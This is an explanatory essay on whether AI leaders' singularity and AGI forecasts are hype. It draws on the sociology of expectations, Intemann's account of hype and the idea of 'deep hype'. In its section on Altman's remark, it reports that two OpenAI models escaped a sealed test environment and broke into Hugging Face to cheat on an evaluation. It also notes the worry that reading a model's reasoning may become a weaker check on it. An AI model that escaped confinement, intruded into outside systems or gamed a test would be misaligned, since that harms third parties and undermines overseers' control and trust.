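# Why forecasts of an AI singularity are often treated as hype

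## What a singularity forecast says and who makes one

A singularity forecast is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) far beyond human ability will arrive soon, or has begun to arrive, and will transform society quickly. For decades such forecasts came mostly from mathematicians, futurists and novelists. Since the end of 2024 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, which build some of the world's most capable AI systems, have all made them. In July 2026 two of the four said that the singularity had already begun. Many listeners call these forecasts hype, meaning that the speakers claim more than their evidence justifies and that the claim brings them attention, money or support.

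### The terms and their history

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but people draw the line in different places. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities and is not satisfied by high scores on narrow tests. He has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity unaided, as Einstein did in 1915 (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed his company had reached AGI, but he set no such test. He left users to decide whether the company's new model met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*).

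Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people at nearly every intellectual task. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define it a little more strictly in *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including military and economic ones. They expect it to follow quickly once AI has human-level generality, because they see no ceiling at the human level. They point out that within a year, programs for the board game Go went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But Hassabis, whose company built the winning program, said in a conversation at Stanford, reported by McDowell (2026), that games suited early AI research because they are self-contained and have clear objectives. Much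 intellectual work has neither property, so the Go example shows that such a jump can happen, but not how widely it will.

The third term, recursive self-improvement, is a process in which AI builds better AI, which is then better at building AI itself. To improve a model, the staff of an AI company think of a change to the way they train it, write the code, run an experiment and read the result. As models take over these jobs, one generation helps to produce the next, and if the models work faster or better than the people they replace, the next generation comes sooner. Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, dated a drastic speed-up in AI to roughly the summer of 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main cause. As a small example, Fried reported that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as its first model for which other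 models played a significant role in supervising the training.

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, set out the idea in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, this machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In 1993 the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the event the "singularity", by analogy with the point at which a physical model breaks down, and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years.

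The futurist Ray Kurzweil popularized the term with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Kurzweil expected AI to reach human-level intelligence around 2029 and humans and computers to essentially merge around 2045. Most of today's forecasters who speak of an intelligence explosion leave a much shorter gap than those sixteen years.

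### Three claims, each with a direction and a speed

A singularity forecast contains several predictions. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and this feedback will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this process will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable people at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that these superintelligent systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, whereas electricity and the internet took decades to change how people live. Some proponents of the third claim predict a century of technological progress in a decade, and others predict economic growth without historical precedent.

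Williams observes that each claim combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast and how far it will go. Someone can believe that AI will take over a growing share of AI research but doubt that it will take over most of it by 2029, or expect machines to surpass people at more and more tasks but remain poor at some for a long time. Hardly anyone denies that AI will change the economy, but people disagree about whether the change will take five years or fifty.

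The timeline depends heavily on how much faster each generation of AI is built than the last. In a toy example, the first generation of AI built by AI takes a year to produce. If every later generation takes half as long as the one before, ten generations take about two years. If each takes nine tenths as long, they take about six and a half years, and if the interval never shrinks, they take ten. People who expect two years and people who expect ten can therefore agree that AI will build AI and differ only about this ratio. Each generation could even take longer than the last, if every improvement required more chips and longer experiments.

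For the first claim, Williams cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. METR tracks the length of software tasks that the best models complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, or a little more than threefold a year, and every three to four months since 2024, or eightfold to sixteenfold a year. METR has also found that Anthropic's models have improved on standard tests at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and judged that AI itself probably caused most of the current acceleration. These are strong reasons to take the first claim seriously, including what it says about speed. They are much less relevant to the third claim, because how fast a hospital or a power grid changes depends on many things besides how capable the software is.

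Williams himself is sceptical of the full set of claims. He argues that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and that predicting the largest and fastest transformation in human history within the next few years is about as extraordinary as a claim can be. But he concedes that none of the sceptical arguments he knows is decisive, and that the best of them count only against the predicted speed and scale. If those arguments are right, self-improvement will be slower, superintelligence patchier and social change more gradual than the forecasters think, but change will still go in the direction they predict.

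The forecast also requires all three claims to be true. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance if the earlier ones hold should give all three together about 51 per cent. A listener can therefore find every step likely and still think the whole forecast is only about as likely as not.

### What the company leaders have said

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a monthly survey of AI experts, has collected prominent forecasts by the company leaders from December 2024 to August 2025. Sources for 2026 include Amodei's own essays, most recently Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and interviews with and posts by the other leaders. Elon Musk gave one of his estimates to *The Economist* in July 2026. Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper report, paraphrased him as saying that in about five years AI will exceed the intelligence of all humanity,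 including its knowledge and culture. Ingham (2026), in *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*, reported a five-year forecast from Musk to British readers that same month, but used the looser phrase "human intelligence", which could mean one person's intelligence or everyone's combined.

| Speaker and position | Date | Statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | January 2025 | By 2026 or 2027, AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | Forecasting Research Institute |
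| Amodei | September 2026 | Of recursive self-improvement: "it is starting to happen across the industry" | Amodei |
| Amodei | November 2026 | "AI is surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain" | Amodei |
| Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI | January 2025 | "AGI will probably get developed during" Donald Trump's second term | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Altman | July 2026 | "We are now, like, in the singularity" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
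| Elon Musk, head of xAI and Tesla | December 2024 | AI likely to pass "any single human by the end of 2025", then "maybe all humans by 2027/2028" | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Musk | July 2026 | "We are in the Singularity" | Quiroz-Gutierrez |
| Musk | July 2026 | AI to exceed the intelligence of all humanity in about five years (paraphrase) | Népszava |
| Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AGI "maybe in the next five to 10 years" | Forecasting Research Institute |
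| Hassabis | June 2026 | In ten years people will realise that "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now" | McDowell |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | AGI in two to three years: "It's soon" | Kanchwala |

The four men do not all make the same forecast. Musk's dated statements concern Williams's second claim, that machines will outstrip people, and Amodei's statement of September 2026 concerns the first. All four have addressed the third claim, which concerns social change. Hassabis expects AI to have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and in May 2025 he said that it could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years. That August, when a user of Musk's social network wrote that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030, Musk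 replied that the estimate was about right. Altman, by contrast, argued in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", that the transformation would unfold gradually, as people got used to one new capability after another.

The tense of these statements also changed over these two years. Those from 2024 and 2025 name years, so anyone can later compare them with events. Several from 2026 describe the present, and critics dispute whether a remark like Altman's in July can be true or false. A few give no date. For example, Amodei (2026) wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power", which commits him to very little.

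Forecasters who give dates have not all moved them in the same direction. Hassabis has brought his window for AGI closer, from 2030–2035 in August 2025 to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, although Kanchwala notes that outlets disagree about the steps in between. His latest estimate is within a year of the date Kurzweil chose in 2005. Musk's date has moved slightly later. In December 2024 he said AI was about 100 per cent likely to exceed all humans combined by 2030, and a year and a half later he forecast it within five years, by 2031.

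Not all the leaders want what they predict to come quickly. In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and he has called on the whole industry to slow the improvement of its models. The experts also argue with each other in public, as they did at Davos in January 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

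### Belief, doubt and ridicule

Reactions to singularity forecasts range from alarm to mockery. In 2025, Bensinger and colleagues would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and they expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed that year were more sceptical. On average they gave a 23 per cent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI that outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer, and a 28 per cent chance to a slow scenario in which AI remains a useful assistant. The computer scientist Cal Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, rejects the forecast outright. He argues that nobody knows how to build such machines or whether they are possible, and he calls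 recursive self-improvement a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have peddled since the 1960s. O'Sullivan (2025), in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, makes the political objection that the industry's "prophets" present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep humanity safe from it. When Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, offered mock congratulations, called AGI a marketing term and listed the singularity alongside the television series *CSI: Miami*. Such mockery dates back to at least 2016, when Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk to web developers in Zagreb, was subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People". Yet the word has also become respectable enough for the business magazine Fortune to publish *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026) in a package titled "Welcome to the Singularity".

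People who call these forecasts hype have several complaints. Some say the terms are too vague to test. Others point to the money the forecasters stand to make, and suspect that even their warnings are a kind of advertising. Almost everyone can also recall earlier predictions of thinking machines that failed. Any of these complaints could be fair and the forecast still correct, since someone who profits from a forecast may still be right. Which complaints are good reasons to call a singularity forecast hype, and how much should each one lower a listener's confidence in it?

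## What hype is and what promises about technology do

A speaker hypes a technology by making stronger or more confident claims about it than the evidence justifies, in a way that draws attention, money or support. Judging whether a claim is hype means comparing it with the evidence available when the speaker made it, regardless of whether the speaker believed it or whether it later came true.

Hype differs from lying, honest error and false forecasts. A liar asserts something he believes is untrue. A person makes an honest error when her claim fits the evidence but the evidence turns out to be misleading. A forecast is false when events contradict it, and careful forecasters regularly make false forecasts. Someone who gives each of ten events a 70 per cent chance should expect about three of them not to happen.

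### Two invented cases

A founder can hype her company without lying. Suppose she sincerely believes it will build AGI within two years and tells investors that it will, but a careful reader of the same evidence with no stake in the company would put the chance at one in five. Her claim is hype because it greatly overstates the odds, even though she believes it. Her sincerity affects how much anyone should blame her, but her investors have still put their money into a much riskier venture than the one she described.

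A forecast can come true and still be hype if the forecaster had no good grounds for it. Suppose a promoter who knows nothing about AI announces at a conference that AGI will arrive in two years, because two years sounds exciting, and AGI arrives on time. If a hundred promoters made similar forecasts about a hundred unrelated inventions, each with a one-in-five chance of coming true, about twenty would be right, with no better grounds than the other eighty. So if AGI arrives in 2028, that will show that some forecasts were correct, but whether the forecasters had good reasons in 2024 depends on what they knew then.

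### Exaggeration in science

In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, the philosopher Kristen Intemann (2022) gives a similar account of hype in science communication. She distinguishes hype from fraud, such as the fabricated claims of the blood-testing company Theranos. Hype can start from sound research and contain no false statements. In 2016 the *Washington Post* reported that researchers were "stunned" by a stem-cell trial in which a stroke patient walked again. The trial had eighteen patients and tested only whether the treatment was safe, so it could not show that the treatment worked. The article mentioned both facts, but a lay reader could easily have concluded that stem cells cure strokes. Omissions can have the same effect. News stories about athletes who swear by injections of platelet-rich plasma seldom mention that there is little evidence the injections heal most sports injuries.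 An AI company that publishes its model's best result but not how often the model fails would mislead readers in the same way.

Scientists cannot make predictions without going beyond their evidence. For Intemann, exaggeration becomes hype when it is inappropriate, which depends on two value judgements. The first is about what the audience needs. A researcher may reasonably stress the promise of her field in a grant application, because the experts who read it can check her claims, whereas the public usually cannot. The second is about how much evidence is enough, given the harm a mistake would do. In 2020, several heads of government praised hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 based on studies with fewer than forty patients each. Lupus patients who relied on the drug then faced shortages, and some COVID-19 patients refused to join trials of other treatments.

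The same claim about AI can be tolerable for one audience and hype for another. A venture capitalist who hears that AGI is two years away can hire people to examine the claim, while a student choosing a degree has to accept or reject it without that help.

Intemann reserves the word "hype" for optimistic exaggeration and calls the pessimistic kind "alarmism". Singularity forecasts often contain both, as when Amodei predicts mass unemployment and cures for most major diseases within the same few years. The definition at the start of this section covers both, because frightening claims can also attract attention and support. "Criti-hype", for example, is criticism that spreads a seller's inflated account of a product. But Intemann accepts some warnings based on limited evidence. In the late 1990s the biologist Patricia Hunt used evidence from mice to raise the alarm about bisphenol A, a chemical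 in baby bottles. Intemann argues that this could be reasonable because the possible harm to children was grave. By the same reasoning, a one-in-five chance of AGI within two years could well justify telling a government to prepare, though it would not justify telling savers that AGI will make them rich.

Intemann's account also shows why we cannot detect hype by counting how often an article mentions benefits and risks. One study of North American news about the gene-editing technique CRISPR found that 61 per cent of articles discussed risks or concerns, and praised the coverage as balanced. Intemann replies that many of the articles dwelt on "designer babies", a remote prospect, when more pressing concerns included unintended changes to the genome. A speech that gives equal time to curing cancer and to human extinction may likewise overstate both.

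Intemann worries that hype gives people good reason to distrust scientists, even when nobody believes it. The evidence that hype actually reduces trust is weaker. In the experiment reported in *The hype effect*, 622 people in the United States each watched one of ten news videos about AI, with different degrees of exaggeration. The exaggeration had little direct effect on how credible they found scientists. But an experiment with a single video cannot show the effect of years of overclaiming, and a survey of viewers cannot settle whether distrust is deserved, which is Intemann's concern.

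### From promise to requirement

A forecast is a claim that evidence can support or fail to support, but making one also changes what other people do. Scholars who study this effect call their field the sociology of expectations (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006). Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe their approach as a move from looking into the future to looking at it. They ask how people use talk of the future to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty in the present.

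The field's central idea is that promises about technology turn into requirements. Harro van Lente drew this conclusion in his doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), from studies of a research project at the chemical company AKZO, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. Promises become requirements in several steps, and the race for AGI has gone through each of them.

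Hype starts with a promise broad enough for many people to see their own interests in it. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that "AGI" entered mainstream business talk in 2018, when OpenAI declared its mission to ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity". Such a promise attracts allies. In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI, and in April 2025 a group led by the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company, then the largest funding round for a private technology start-up.

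When a promise about a technology attracts allies, it also creates obligations. *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy* (Borup and Konrad, 2004) explains that a vague promise leads people to specify what the technology must do. These specifications justify a protected space, meaning a budget and a project that outsiders leave alone for a while. The researchers then have to deliver or make a more precise promise, which starts the process again. Over several rounds, the gap between promise and technology may shrink. AGI was promised as a benefit to humanity, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to treat it as achieved once it had generated at least $100 billion in profits.

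The sociologist Jens Beckert (2016), in *Fictional expectations and the crisis of contemporary capitalism*, observes that competition makes every firm fear that others will oust it, so when one firm moves early the rest have to follow. Even a company that thinks AGI unlikely has a reason to pursue it, because it could lose its whole market if it abstains and is wrong. Governments reason in the same way. Military analysts in the United States have warned of an "AGI arms race" with China, and President Trump endorsed Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. By this stage the promise has become a requirement, and people work towards AGI because everyone else does. This helps explain why Amodei, who wants AI to advance more slowly, asks for legislation and industry-wide restraint, since a firm that slowed down alone might lose its place.

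These steps would follow whether or not the promise was well founded, so a race is no evidence that AGI is hype. But the amount companies have invested is not good evidence that AGI is near either, because firms that merely fear being left behind would also invest.

### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

If promises move money and people, they can help to bring about what they describe. Beckert calls the beliefs involved "fictional expectations", meaning pictures of the future, and of how it will come about, that people act on as if they were true because nobody can calculate what will happen. Anyone who invests in a new product or trains for a career needs such a picture, so the term is not an insult. An earlier paper, *Imagined Futures* (Beckert 2011), compares these expectations to novels, whose writers pretend to assert things without meaning to deceive anyone. Hype can enter because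 an investor listening to a founder, unlike someone reading a novel, may not know which sentences report facts and which describe a hope.

Beckert's clearest example of a statement that changed what it described comes from the European debt crisis. In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, said the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. Interest rates on Greek and Portuguese debt fell at once, although nothing else about the two economies had changed. Pessimistic stories can also come true because people believe them. In 1997 investors took Thailand's troubles as a sign of trouble elsewhere in Asia, withdrew their money from countries such as South Korea, and so caused the difficulties they feared. But confident predictions often fail. The book *Dow 36,000*, published in 1999, forecast that the main American share index would rise from about 10,600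 points to 36,000 within six years, but in 2005 it was still below 11,000.

Talk can move interest rates because they depend directly on what lenders believe, but a machine's abilities don't depend directly on belief. A persuasive promise can attract talented researchers and funding for data centres. Both make success more likely, but the promise can't make a flawed method work. Brown and Michael studied one such case, the attempt to transplant animal organs into people. Early promises brought in investment, but the human immune system still rejected the organs, and doctors worried about animal diseases spreading to patients.

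A founder's forecast can therefore be a little more likely to come true than the same forecast from a bystander, because it may help raise money for the project. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of success without new money and a 30 per cent chance with it. A founder who raises the money by announcing that the project will succeed has tripled its chances, but she has also claimed certainty about something that will probably fail.

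### Do the people who build AI believe in it most?

In *The Certainty Trough*, Donald MacKenzie (1998), a sociologist who had earlier written a history of nuclear missile guidance, argues that certainty about a technology varies with people's distance from the work. In his account, which Brown and Michael summarise, the people who produce the knowledge are quite uncertain because they see how untidy the work is. People who use or promote the results without producing them are more certain. Outsiders, including competitors and people with moral or political objections, are also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users sit in a trough between two peaks. Listeners often assume that the people closest to a technology will be the most confident in it, which MacKenzie argues is too simple.

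Brown and Michael found the pattern in their interviews about animal organs, but with a complication that matters for AI. Scientists who were also entrepreneurs made strong public claims about work they considered uncertain in the laboratory. Brown and Michael suggest that the same person can doubt the work as a researcher and make promises about it as a user of that research who needs investors. They do not accuse these scientists of dishonesty.

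AI companies fit this picture in part. Altman spent much of his career as an investor, which would place him in the trough. Hassabis is both a scientist and a chief executive, and he speaks as both when he sets a demanding test for AGI but also says that it is coming soon. The scepticism of outsiders such as Newport also fits.

The crucial part of the pattern, that researchers inside the companies are less certain than their own executives, is harder to confirm. Testing it would require asking both groups, in private, the same questions about what will happen by specific dates. It might also turn out to be wrong. Staff at an AI company see the bugs and failed experiments, but they also see new models before anyone else does. If those models are much better than the public ones, closeness to the work could make people more confident. The argument that the people who build AI believe in it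 is therefore weak until we know which people said so and to whom.

### The trouble with the hype cycle

Many people who call AI hype have in mind the "hype cycle", a curve the consultancy Gartner introduced in 1995. In it, expectations for a new technology rise sharply to a peak, fall into disillusionment, and then recover to a modest and steady level. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine note in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients decide when to invest. If the curve is right, today's excitement about AGI must be a peak, and a fall will come next.

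Brown and Michael point out that this kind of reasoning is circular. Analysts who use the model infer from high expectations that a technology is at an early stage, then use the early stage to explain the high expectations. An analyst who places AGI at the peak is only restating that people are excited about it, and has learned nothing about whether the excitement is justified.

The curve also fits history poorly. Hydrogen fuel had two separate periods of enthusiasm, in the 1970s and around 2000, according to *The role of overpromising in system change*. Borup and Konrad observe that expectations in a field can collapse and recover several times, sometimes in a new form and sometimes almost unchanged. One person Brown and Michael interviewed about animal organs thought the first phase was ending and had no idea whether there would be a second, although Gartner's curve includes one. Some technologies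 never recover from disappointment, and others might never have a serious disappointment, so the curve cannot be relied on to predict the future of AI.

### Deep hype

Belsunces Gonçalves thinks that AGI also departs from the usual pattern because its promises never have to end in disappointment. He calls this "deep hype", a long-running habit of overpromising that places the transformation of civilisation in an undefined future, where hardly anyone can check it. Ordinary hype relies on the sense that an opportunity will soon pass, while deep hype sustains the sense of opportunity for years by presenting AGI as near enough to require action but too distant to test.

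In his view, overlapping uncertainties sustain it. He calls four of them constitutive, because they concern AGI itself, and five consequential, because they concern its effects.

| Uncertainty | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual (constitutive) | What "general" means | Most papers on AGI do not define "general purpose" |
| Application (constitutive) | What AGI would be for | Hassabis mentions curing diseases, finding new energy sources and colonising the galaxy |
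| Temporal (constitutive) | When it will arrive | In 2024 Altman put superintelligence "a few thousand days" away |
| Value (constitutive) | How it would make money | AGI has no clear business model |
| Governance (consequential) | Who should control it | Altman warned the US Senate of AGI's dangers in 2023; the scientist Gary Marcus told the same hearing that it was not close |
| Economic (consequential) | What happens to prices, jobs and inequality | Altman expects many goods to become far cheaper; others expect wider inequality |
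| Geopolitical (consequential) | Whether one country will dominate | Analysts compare AGI to nuclear weapons |
| Existential (consequential) | Whether humanity flourishes or dies out | The researcher Ben Goertzel hopes that people will upload their minds; others fear extinction |
| Ethical (consequential) | Whether anyone has a duty to build it | The investor Marc Andreessen calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

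Each open question makes the promise easier to defend after a setback. If a product disappoints, its maker can point to another use or a later date. A company that promises something narrowly defined, such as a new kind of insulin, can fail in a way that everyone recognises, but a company that promises general intelligence can nearly always say that it is on the way.

Venture capital funds young technology companies and, Belsunces Gonçalves argues, encourages them to overpromise. Venture capitalists buy shares in companies that may never make a profit, hoping that a few will grow enormously. He describes their business as speculative in four ways. They imagine markets that do not exist yet, pay for companies that lose money, bet on inventions that nobody has made, and present some of these bets as a way to safeguard humanity. Founders who describe a vast future are more likely to get funded,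 and the funding then makes that future look more plausible to the next investor.

Belsunces Gonçalves explains a good deal about how talk of AGI survives disappointment, but he largely assumes that the promise is empty. He acknowledges that researchers disagree about whether AGI is feasible, yet he later says that it works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". If AGI were impossible, every promise to build it would be an overpromise. He cites five works for the view that AGI is infeasible or beyond current methods, two of them from before ChatGPT. He also cites researchers who think that language models already are AGI, and a 2020 OpenAI paper suggesting that models improve as they grow, an idea he concedes the success of ChatGPT reinforced. That paper was evidence for at least part of the promise, so anyone judging whether AGI is hype has to weigh it.

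Many of the forecasts also give much nearer and more precise dates than the theory suggests. The first of Musk's deadlines has already passed, and Amodei's unemployment forecast will have come true or failed by May 2030. Some forecasts have also stayed near the same date, although Belsunces Gonçalves could reply that forecasters who miss one date simply name another. In 2011 Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave AGI an even chance of arriving by 2028. In October 2026 Hassabis said 2028 or 2029, whereas he would have said 2043 if the company's leaders had always kept AGI seventeen years away. The two men may not have meant quite the same thing by AGI, and both may be wrong, but people will be able to tell fairly soon.

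The term "deep hype" better describes the undated promises. Hassabis has said that if AGI solves the world's most basic problems, people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". He gave no year for this, and nobody now alive is likely to be able to show that he was wrong.

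## Undefined terms and forecasts that cannot be checked

A forecast informs people by ruling something out. A forecast of rain tomorrow is wrong if the day stays dry, so a listener who trusts it takes an umbrella. But no weather could disprove a forecast that the weather is about to get interesting, so a listener learns nothing about tomorrow from it. Many critics think singularity forecasts also cannot be proved wrong, and conclude that nobody should change their plans because of one.

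The critics are right about any forecast that rules nothing out. But some of the company leaders' statements about AI are much more definite than others, so each needs its own test.

### What makes a forecast checkable

People can check a forecast if it names an event, a date, a probability and a way to judge the outcome. A bet made in August 2026 has all four, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives its terms. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that the American economy would soon grow explosively, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other bet against it. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real output per person is at least 15 per cent above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. The two sides will settle the bet using official figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against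 $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20 per cent.

The bettors also settled some awkward cases in advance. If output per person falls from 100 to 80 in a deep recession and climbs back to 95 a year later, that growth of almost 19 per cent doesn't count, because 95 is still below the old peak. If statisticians ever include AI systems in the population, the bettors will still divide output by the number of humans.

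Even so, the bet tests less than its title suggests. Growth from any cause would count, not just growth from AI. The odds imply only that MacAskill's side puts the chance above 20 per cent and Moll's side puts it below. If growth stays ordinary, that will be much stronger evidence against a forecast of 95 per cent than against one of 30 per cent.

### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Altman made this remark on the podcast *Relentless* in July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Altman added, "This is the moment." Altman was referring to the present and expressed no doubt, but he named no event that anyone could look for and gave no way to judge whether it had happened.

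Journalists had to define the singularity themselves, and their definitions differed. Quiroz-Gutierrez took it to mean AI that surpasses humans. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) described it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution, and The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* described it as the point at which people can no longer keep up with how AI improves itself. Altman could be right under the Axios definition but wrong under the other two.

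The older definitions are stricter. No machine in July 2026 was ultraintelligent in Good's sense, which requires it to be far ahead of any person at every intellectual activity. Axios reported in August that people still chose the research goals and checked the results when AI companies built new models. Altman apparently did not think machines had got that far either, since *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in June he still expected AI to surpass human intelligence in the future.

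Vinge described machines that exceed human intelligence and improve themselves so quickly that people can no longer predict or control what happens. He thought the event that set this off would probably be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved. The Hugging Face break-in did surprise OpenAI, but OpenAI was able to shut the models down, so the break-in was not the runaway process Vinge described.

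Kurzweil's forecast is even further off. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), an essay hosted by the University of Southern California, quotes him as saying that by 2045 people will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by merging with AI. Nobody has done this yet, which is consistent with his forecast.

Altman's remark is true only under his own definition of the singularity. He wrote in his June 2025 blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the singularity happens bit by bit, and the merge happens slowly". AI was certainly improving bit by bit in July 2026, but it was also doing so thirteen months earlier, when Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." If the singularity is a gradual process that had already begun, "this is the moment" adds no information.

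Steady exponential growth makes the problem worse because it can make any year look like a turning point. Altman describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". If a quantity doubles every year, the next year's increase always equals its present level, so no year is special. The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes this point in Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, and warns against treating the feeling of being at a turning point as evidence of one. According to the philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*, anyone claiming a singularity must at least name a quantity and predict that its growth will accelerate and lead to a break in human history. Altman's gentle version leaves out the break, so it is unclear why he calls it a singularity.

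Readers have disagreed about the essay since it appeared. Kahn's *Past the event horizon?* (2025) described a heated argument on social media, under a headline that said new research supported Altman. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes superintelligence seriously, but in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* he objected to the essay's reassurance because he thinks things will go badly by default. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of Altman's statements to sales pitches and summed up the essay's thesis as "AI is all upside". That is a little unfair, since Altman predicts that whole classes of jobs will disappear and says that making AI safe is still an unsolved problem.

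The essay also contains forecasts that people can at least roughly check. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely" bring systems that can work out novel insights. By August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI's Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, which supports his forecast. He also wrote that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, but "may" allows for both outcomes, so he won't have been wrong if they don't arrive.

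### The replies, and what has happened since

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that, as far as he knew, none of the executives had defined "singularity". He tried several definitions himself and found that AI met none of them. He argued that technology had not escaped human control, because a person at OpenAI had launched the test that led to the break-in, the usual safeguards were missing, and people could still switch the models off. He also pointed to employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI and were now hiring again.

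The rehiring is evidence about how fast AI is changing the economy, but it provides little evidence about whether machines can outthink people in a laboratory, which could happen years before most employers notice. Marcus's point about control has held up better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. But people can only stop a system if they notice that something is wrong. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the company could rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning to see what they were doing.

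Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, who proposed a two-part test. First, AI would have to escape its confinement and human control. Second, it would have to set its own goals and be able to sustain itself. Jackson said the models had crossed a boundary but were still trying to finish a task people had given them. Nothing OpenAI has published since then contradicts him. In September, the company reported that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

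Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter argued in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that AI cannot make itself smarter. A language model's internal settings, called weights, are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. Making a better model takes another training run, which people have to start.

The facts about weights are correct, but the conclusion depends on what "itself" means. Good's argument needs only a machine that can design a better machine, not one that rewrites its own mind while it runs, and a model with fixed weights can help to do that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that by May 2026 the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it added to its own systems. In one narrow research task, speeding up a program that trains a small AI model, Claude made the program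 about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

OpenAI's figures from September weaken the objection further. By mid-August, its research staff were running AI agents for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. An agent's day is not equivalent to a person's, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once. But Riemer and Peter's description of AI as taking part in improving "some of their system's components" already understates how much of the work AI does. Their argument now depends mostly on their remark that people start every training run, which is still true.

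A test for the singularity can also be too easy to meet. Jon Crowcroft, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Live Science that people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and that programmers have long used software to improve software. If any help from AI in building AI counts as the singularity, it began decades ago. The test should be based on how much of the work AI does and how much that speeds up the next generation.

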